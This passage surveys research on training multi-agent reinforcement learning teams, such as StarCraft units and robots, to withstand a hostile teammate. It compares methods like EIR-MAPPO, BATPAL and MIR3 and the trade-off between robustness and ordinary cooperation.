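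| Neutral bystanders (Peng and colleagues) | The attacker's own units in the environment and a simulator with the frozen team | Win rate on 8m fell from 95% to 8% | Requires no break-in, but works only where outsiders can enter |

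## Training teams to withstand a hostile member

A team whose members always trust each other is easy to mislead, but removing that trust gives up much of the benefit of working together. Suppose a marine can either advance with a teammate or defend a position alone. Advancing earns the team 10 points if the teammate is loyal and 0 if it is hostile, while defending earns 6 either way. A marine that always defends is protected against a hostile teammate, but it earns 4 points less than it could in every battle with a loyal one.

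Early defences such as M3DDPG and a related method, ROMAX, train each agent as if all its teammates might act against it. In the Byzantine paper, Li and colleagues argue that this makes teams too cautious, because an attacker is unlikely to control every teammate. They instead train agents to infer from behaviour which teammates are hostile and to cooperate with the rest.

### Hidden types and updated beliefs

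One approach models the problem as a Bayesian game, in which each agent i has a randomly assigned hidden type θᵢ, 0 for loyal or 1 for hostile. Half the training episodes have no hostile agent, and the other half have one, with every agent equally likely to be chosen.

An agent starts with a prior belief about its teammates and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose it gives a teammate a 0.2 probability of being hostile. It also knows that a hostile teammate would retreat at this moment with probability 0.6 and a loyal one with probability 0.1. If the teammate retreats, the new belief is

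P(hostile | retreat) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

If the same probabilities apply at the next step, a second retreat raises the belief to 0.9, while any other action lowers it to 0.4. One odd action therefore doesn't mark a teammate as hostile for the rest of the battle.

This calculation requires information about how loyal and hostile members behave, which a deployed agent lacks. Li and colleagues therefore train a recurrent network to estimate each member's type, loyal or hostile, from the agent's own history. They train the network on the true types, which are available in the simulator, and give its estimates to the agent's policy as an extra input. However, the training covers only certain attackers, so the estimates may be wrong for a hostile member that behaves differently.

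### Planning on prior or updated beliefs

Let V_θ be the team's expected return when the types are θ. The model distinguishes two ways of planning against the most harmful attacker:

- **Ex ante:** maximise Σ p(θ) · min V_θ, where p(θ) is the prior belief.
- **Ex interim:** maximise Σ p(θ | hᵢ) · min V_θ, where p(θ | hᵢ) is the belief after agent i has seen the history hᵢ.

In both cases, the minimum is over the attacker's policies and the sum is over the possible types.

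In the first example, with a prior probability of 0.2 that the teammate is hostile, the marine earns 8 on average by advancing and 6 by defending, so an ex ante marine always advances. An ex interim marine first watches whether its teammate retreats. If the teammate retreats, advancing is worth only 4, so the marine defends. Otherwise, the probability that the teammate is hostile drops to 0.1 and advancing is worth 9, so the marine advances. The teammate retreats 20% of the time, so the ex interim marine averages 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.4, compared with 8 for the ex ante marine. If it knew the teammate's type for certain, it would average 9.2.

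Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, ex interim planning does at least as well as ex ante planning against the worst attacker. As evidence accumulates, the agent's beliefs converge on the true types, provided every type had a prior probability above zero. The agent can then plan for its actual situation, which does at least as well as any plan that compromises between several situations.

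The proof relies on hostile members revealing themselves through their behavior. If one behaves exactly like a loyal member until a decisive moment, its teammates' beliefs about it don't change until then. The guarantee also applies only in the limit of infinite play, and a StarCraft battle may end before the beliefs settle.

The best response to a hostile member may also need to be random. If an agent always makes the same choice in a matching game, a hostile partner can learn to choose the opposite. This is why Li and colleagues built their method, EIR-MAPPO, on MAPPO, whose policies can randomise.

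EIR-MAPPO trains the team and the attacker together and updates the attacker more often, so that the team always faces something close to the worst possible attacker. In theory, the attacker could instead have a much higher learning rate, but Li and colleagues found that this made training unstable. They prove that the method converges under several assumptions, including that a stable equilibrium exists.

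### Tests in a matrix game, foraging and StarCraft

In the matrix game, two agents play 100 rounds. In one state they score by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different actions. A hostile partner can spoil every round against a predictable agent, but an agent that picks at random still succeeds half the time, so the highest score a team can count on under attack is 50. The other tests were a foraging task with four agents and the battle of four marines against three.

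Li and colleagues froze each finished team, including its belief network, and trained a new attacker against every member in turn. In all three environments, EIR-MAPPO came close to the maximum under attack, which they give as 50 in the matrix game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft. It also did about as well as a version told the true types.

EIR-MAPPO also beat the comparison methods on average across a wider range of problems, including teammates acting at random, falsified observations and attackers trained against other teams. The average margin was 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft. Because these averages include mild disturbances, they don't show how much the method helps against the worst attacker.

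The results with falsified observations support the earlier argument that an observation attack harms a team through the actions it causes. EIR-MAPPO withstood falsified observations without training against them. RMAAC, which was designed for falsified observations, did not withstand attackers that controlled actions.

To test the value of beliefs, Li and colleagues compared EIR-MAPPO with an ex ante version that had no belief network, and the ex ante version did worse. According to the published settings, neither version's policy network had memory, so the recurrent belief network may have been the only memory either team had. Some of EIR-MAPPO's advantage could therefore come from having memory rather than from its beliefs. The version given the true types did well without needing to remember evidence, which suggests that knowing who is hostile matters most. Giving the ex ante team a recurrent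 policy would separate the effect of memory from the effect of beliefs.

Without an attacker, EIR-MAPPO performed about as well as ordinary MAPPO, partly because the training procedure saved a more robust version of the team only if its cooperative reward had not fallen.

### An attacker with an unknown goal

EIR-MAPPO trains a team against an attacker that tries to minimise the team's reward. A real attacker may have another goal, such as avoiding detection, and a malfunctioning member has no goal. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, also point out two problems with the training. The search for a worst attacker can get stuck on a mediocre one, and a team that practises against only one attacker may learn to recognise only that one.

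Their method, BATPAL, groups hostile policies by how much they hurt a reference team, an ordinary frozen MAPPO team. If this team's expected return is V_max without an attack, V_min under the worst attack on a given member and V under the policy in question, then

severity = (V_max − V) / (V_max − V_min)

For 2s3z, Kazari and Dán set V_max to 15.3 and V_min to 4. An attacker that lowers the reference team's return to 10 has a severity of 5.3/11.3, or 0.47. If the severity range is divided into four equal groups, this attacker belongs to the second, which covers 0.25 to 0.5.

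BATPAL trains one attacker for each group. The attacker plays with two teams. With the team in training, it tries to do as much harm as possible. With the reference team, the harm it does must stay within its group's limits, l and h. Training enforces this by minimising

V_current − λ log(V_ref − l) − λ log(h − V_ref)

where V_current and V_ref are the returns of the team in training and the reference team. Both logarithmic terms grow without limit as V_ref approaches the edge of the allowed range, which pushes the attacker back inside. If it leaves the range anyway, the algorithm ignores the harm to the current team until the attacker has returned.

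The agents' belief network estimates both which member is hostile and how severe the attack is. Kazari and Dán prove that two attackers with different severities must choose actions with different probabilities, which gives the team a basis for telling them apart. However, attackers with the same severity can also behave differently. A marine that hides and a marine that blocks a path can do equal damage to the reference team, and would then belong to the same group even though the best response to each may be different.

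They also prove a limit on regret, the return that a team loses by not responding as well as possible. For a team trained against group k out of K, the regret against any attacker in that group is at most

(k / K) · (V_max − V_min)

On 2s3z with four groups, this gives about 2.8 for the mildest group and 11.3 for the most severe, which is the same as with no grouping. The bound also assumes that every agent sees the full state and that the team has trained for one known group, so it does not cover the single team that BATPAL produces.

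### Results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Kazari and Dán compared BATPAL with EIR-MAPPO and two other methods. Gen-Maxmin trains against a teammate that acts as a worst-case attacker half the time and cooperates otherwise, while RAP trains against several worst-case attackers at once. The table gives win rates on 2s3z. The severity attackers come from BATPAL's own training, so only BATPAL had trained against them. None of the teams had trained against the last three attackers, ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2. ACT minimises the team's reward, while DYN-1 and DYN-2 also try to look normal, DYN-2 more so.

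| Team | No attack | Severity attackers, average of four | ACT | DYN-1 | DYN-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATPAL | 98% | 63% | 72% | 52% | 71% |
| EIR-MAPPO | 96% | 19% | 35% | 27% | 56% |
| Gen-Maxmin | 98% | 27% | 22% | 12% | 57% |
| RAP | 94% | 34% | 20% | 21% | 74% |
| Ordinary MAPPO | 96% | 17% | 0% | 10% | 38% |
| Trained against the attacker in question | 100% | 84% | 75% | 83% | 90% |

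This is a large improvement on a map where ordinary teams usually collapse. BATPAL's win rate against ACT is only three points below that of a team trained specifically against ACT. BATPAL also scored highest in 11 of the 12 tests with unfamiliar attackers across 2s3z, MMM, a foraging task and Spread, in which three agents must cover three landmarks. That count excludes the bottom row.

Kazari and Dán also state that BATPAL "almost always" beats the other robust methods against the attackers those methods trained with, but in their figures it won only nine of the 18 comparisons and tied one. That count covers all six environments, including 1c3s5z and 11m. On 2s3z, BATPAL won 50% of its battles against Gen-Maxmin's attacker, while Gen-Maxmin won 64%. Training against a particular attacker is often still the best preparation for it.

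BATPAL is also described as having almost no regret against various unseen attacks. That description fits the results for ACT on 2s3z but not for DYN-1, where BATPAL's win rate was 31 points below the specially trained team's.

The number of groups mattered much more on 2s3z than on MMM. On 2s3z, BATPAL won 16% of its battles against ACT with three groups, 72% with four and 79% with five. On MMM, the win rates were 87%, 89% and 88%. An engineer would need to test several group counts for each task.

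Removing the belief network lowered the win rate against ACT on 2s3z from 72% to 33%. Surprisingly, a version that received the attacker's true group and identity won only 34% of games. Kazari and Dán explain that a severity group doesn't fully describe an attacker. A team that always received the exact label in training may have learned to depend on it too much, whereas a belief network's uncertain estimates better allow for attackers that fit no group well.

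The tests may overestimate how well BATPAL would withstand a determined attacker. Its severity attackers adapted to the team while both were learning, and the attackers from the other methods had trained against other teams. Kazari and Dán do not specify which frozen team ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2 trained against, and they do not report training a new attacker against the finished BATPAL team. Li and colleagues ran that harder test on EIR-MAPPO. Gleave and colleagues found a new weakness when they repeated their attack on a robot that had learned to resist it, and the same could happen with BATPAL.

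### Training without an attacker

Ten agents that can each be loyal or hostile form 1,024 combinations, far more than a team can practise against thoroughly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, proposed a method called MIR3 that needs no attacker during training. A hostile member can mislead the others only if they react to what they observe, so MIR3 makes reacting costly. It replaces the team's reward r with

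r′ = r − λ · I(h; a)

where I(h; a) is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions. Adversarial minority influence started from the same kind of measure, but to increase an attacker's influence.

Suppose a marine faces two situations equally often. If it always shoots in one and always retreats in the other, its history determines its action, and the mutual information between them is 1 bit. If it shoots 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other, the mutual information is only 0.05 bits. The constant λ sets the penalty per bit, so a reaction is worth learning only if it increases the team's reward by more than the penalty it adds.

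The penalty applies to every reaction, including those to enemies and to the marine's own health. Li and colleagues expect the reward to preserve the reactions the task needs and the penalty to remove the rest. They give the example of a robot that waits for its partner to act first, and so never acts if the partner fails. If it depended less on its partner, it would do the job itself.

The penalty comes from a lower bound on the team's performance with and without an attack. The derivation assumes that all histories are equally likely, which the paper acknowledges may not hold in practice. It also drops the reward that the team earns under attack, so the bound is probably loose, and the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

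I(h; a) is too hard to compute exactly, so a separate network estimates an upper bound. To save time with large teams, Li and colleagues replace the histories with the simulator's full state, arguing that the state contains more information. But the agents choose their actions from their histories alone, so the state can't contain more information about those actions than the histories do. This shortcut may therefore miss some reactions to past events.

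### MIR3 in simulation and on real robots

Li and colleagues tested MIR3 on six StarCraft battles with teams based on MADDPG and QMIX. They gave each team extra units because a hostile member would otherwise have made the battles unwinnable. After training, they froze every team and trained a new attacker against each member in turn. MIR3 did better under attack than every comparison method, although the other methods had trained with attackers or simulated disturbances. This result held in all six battles and with both algorithms.

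In the replays of four marines against three, marines trained with ordinary MADDPG followed the hostile marine forward without shooting and died. Teams trained with the other robust methods rarely followed it but no longer concentrated their fire. Marines trained with MIR3 ignored it and still shot at the same enemy. With QMIX, MIR3 made the marines harder to distract, but they were still sometimes distracted.

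The researchers also compared MIR3 with EIR-MAPPO on two tasks with simulated quadrotor drones. EIR-MAPPO did well, but MIR3 did better with either one or two attackers. Li and colleagues report that EIR-MAPPO identified the unreliable drones accurately. They think it did worse because it had too little practice responding to each possible combination, so recognising a hostile member may be easier than learning how to respond to one.

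For the real-world test, the researchers reused the gathering task with ten wheeled robots from their work on adversarial minority influence. They ran each method ten times from the same starting positions. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than that of the next best method, but this percentage depends on where the reward scale starts, so the robots' paths show the difference more clearly. The MIR3 robots gathered without following the attacker, while the attacker misled at least one robot under each of the other robust methods. Ordinary MADDPG failed completely, and several robots never reached the group.

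The attackers had trained against the same teams in simulation and were not retrained on the physical robots. Some of MIR3's advantage may also come from coping better with friction, imprecise positions and other differences from the simulator. In a separate StarCraft test, MIR3 handled random sensor noise, repeated actions and stronger enemies better than the methods that trained against attackers.

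In the gathering task, MIR3 also added only about 3% to the training time of ordinary MADDPG, although the increase reached 55% in a battle of nine marines against eight. The preprint *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) reports that each round of training in the gathering task took 0.63 seconds with MIR3 and between 1.57 and 2.82 seconds with the other robust methods.

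### When less reaction costs cooperation

At the chosen penalty strength, MIR3 teams performed as well as ordinary teams when there was no attacker, and sometimes slightly better. Li and colleagues tested penalty strengths (λ) from 0 to 1 on the battle of four marines against three. Raising λ to as much as 0.0005 made the team more robust without harming cooperation. Above that value, performance collapsed both with and without an attacker, because the penalty discouraged the marines from acting on what they observed. The chosen value, 0.0005, is the last one before the collapse, which leaves little margin for error on a new task.

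Penalising mutual information probably does the most harm where rare reactions matter. Suppose a robot normally does its own job but must help a partner in an emergency. If emergencies take up half of all steps, reacting perfectly to them requires 1 bit of mutual information per step, or 2 bits for each time the robot helps. If they occur once in 1,000 steps, it requires about 0.011 bits per step, but 11.4 bits for each time the robot helps. The rare reaction must therefore add almost six times as much reward per use to be worth learning.

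MIR3 could also hurt performance on tasks where agents must constantly adjust to each other. Two cooks in a narrow kitchen each need to see which way the other is going, and foragers may have to abandon an item when a partner doesn't come. In the marine battles, by contrast, advancing and shooting is a good default whatever the others do. MIR3 did not reduce cooperation in its tests, but they did not include cooking or foraging, so the result may not carry over to those tasks.

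Ignoring a hostile member is also not always the best response. If an agent keeps waiting beside a food item for a teammate that never helps, the others need to notice and look for a different partner. The MIR3 preprint acknowledges that when a task has only one or very few possible attacks, training directly against them may work better.

### Several hostile members and limited attackers

*Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents*, by Nika, Nöther and colleagues, considers an attacker that can control any group of up to k of the n agents. They define an adversarially robust Nash equilibrium, which accounts for possible corrupted agents, and prove that one exists even in games where the agents have different rewards. Their practical method, adversarially robust training (ART), lets each agent learn independently and alternates between improving the agents' policies and strengthening the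 attack. In their experiments, ART made agents more resilient both in cooperative tasks and in tasks that mix cooperation and competition.

The number of possible hostile groups grows quickly, reaching 175 when up to three of ten agents can be hostile. Kazari and Dán extended BATPAL to multiple attackers by treating them as one large agent. On MMM, which has ten units per side, the BATPAL team won 32% of its battles when ACT controlled two members, compared with 24% for RAP and 6% for Gen-Maxmin. When ACT controlled three, every method lost every battle. The BATPAL team had trained for three attackers, so victory may have been impossible with seven loyal units against ten enemies.

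Other researchers limit how much the attacker can interfere. In ROMANCE's training, for example, attackers can replace only a limited number of actions per battle. Kazari and Dán tested the published ROMANCE teams on 2s3z. The teams won 97% of their battles without an attack. Against attackers that controlled one member throughout, they won 23% at the mildest severity and 5% to 8% in the other tests.

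Kazari and Dán point out that the comparison is unfair to ROMANCE, which was not designed for attackers with full control of a team member. Still, the attackers beat ROMANCE's teams easily without being trained specifically against them, and Chen and colleagues found similar weaknesses on other maps. Training against occasional interference seems to give little protection against a member that is hostile all the time.

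### What teams lose when nobody is hostile

Most teams rarely or never meet a hostile member, so a small loss in every ordinary episode can outweigh a large gain under attack. In the marine example, always defending loses 4 points with a loyal teammate and gains 6 with a hostile one, so it raises the average score only if more than 40% of teammates are hostile.

Kazari and Dán measured this loss of performance for four defences. The table gives scores without an attack. The scores are win rates for the two StarCraft maps and rewards rescaled to roughly 0 to 1 for the other tasks.

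| Task | Ordinary MAPPO | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Spread | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 2s3z | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MMM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The protection lowers performance almost imperceptibly in StarCraft, but in foraging EIR-MAPPO lost more than a third of its rescaled score. The rescaling exaggerates this loss. If the rescaling is linear, the original reward fell by about 18%, which is still a large loss for protection that may never be needed. An agent trained to guard against its teammates may be less likely to wait for help with an item it can't collect alone.

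Li and colleagues, by contrast, found no loss in foraging with EIR-MAPPO. Kazari and Dán used a different foraging task, with five agents instead of four, and trained the teams themselves. These results show that a defence that causes no loss in one task can cause a large loss in a closely related one.

BATPAL did not reduce reward on these four tasks, but it took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to train as ordinary MAPPO. EIR-MAPPO took 2.1 to 3.5 times as long. Removing BATPAL's belief network lowered its score on Spread from 1.00 to 0.81 even when no attacker was present, presumably because the team could no longer tell when it was safe to cooperate fully.

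Some of the apparent conflict between robustness and cooperation may come from poor training settings. Across 82,620 experiments, Li and colleagues found that teams that cooperated better also tended to withstand mild disturbances better, although the link weakened as the disturbances grew. Stopping training early, using a higher learning rate for the critic and changing the networks' activation function tended to help. Sharing one policy network among the agents, a common choice with MAPPO, could make teams less robust.

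Combining the better settings improved cooperation by 52.60% and robustness by 34.78% on average. In methods designed for robustness, the same settings raised cooperation by 89.43% and robustness by 65.83%. Comparisons between defences may therefore partly reflect how well each was tuned. But this study tested only partial control of an agent's actions, so better settings may help much less against full control.
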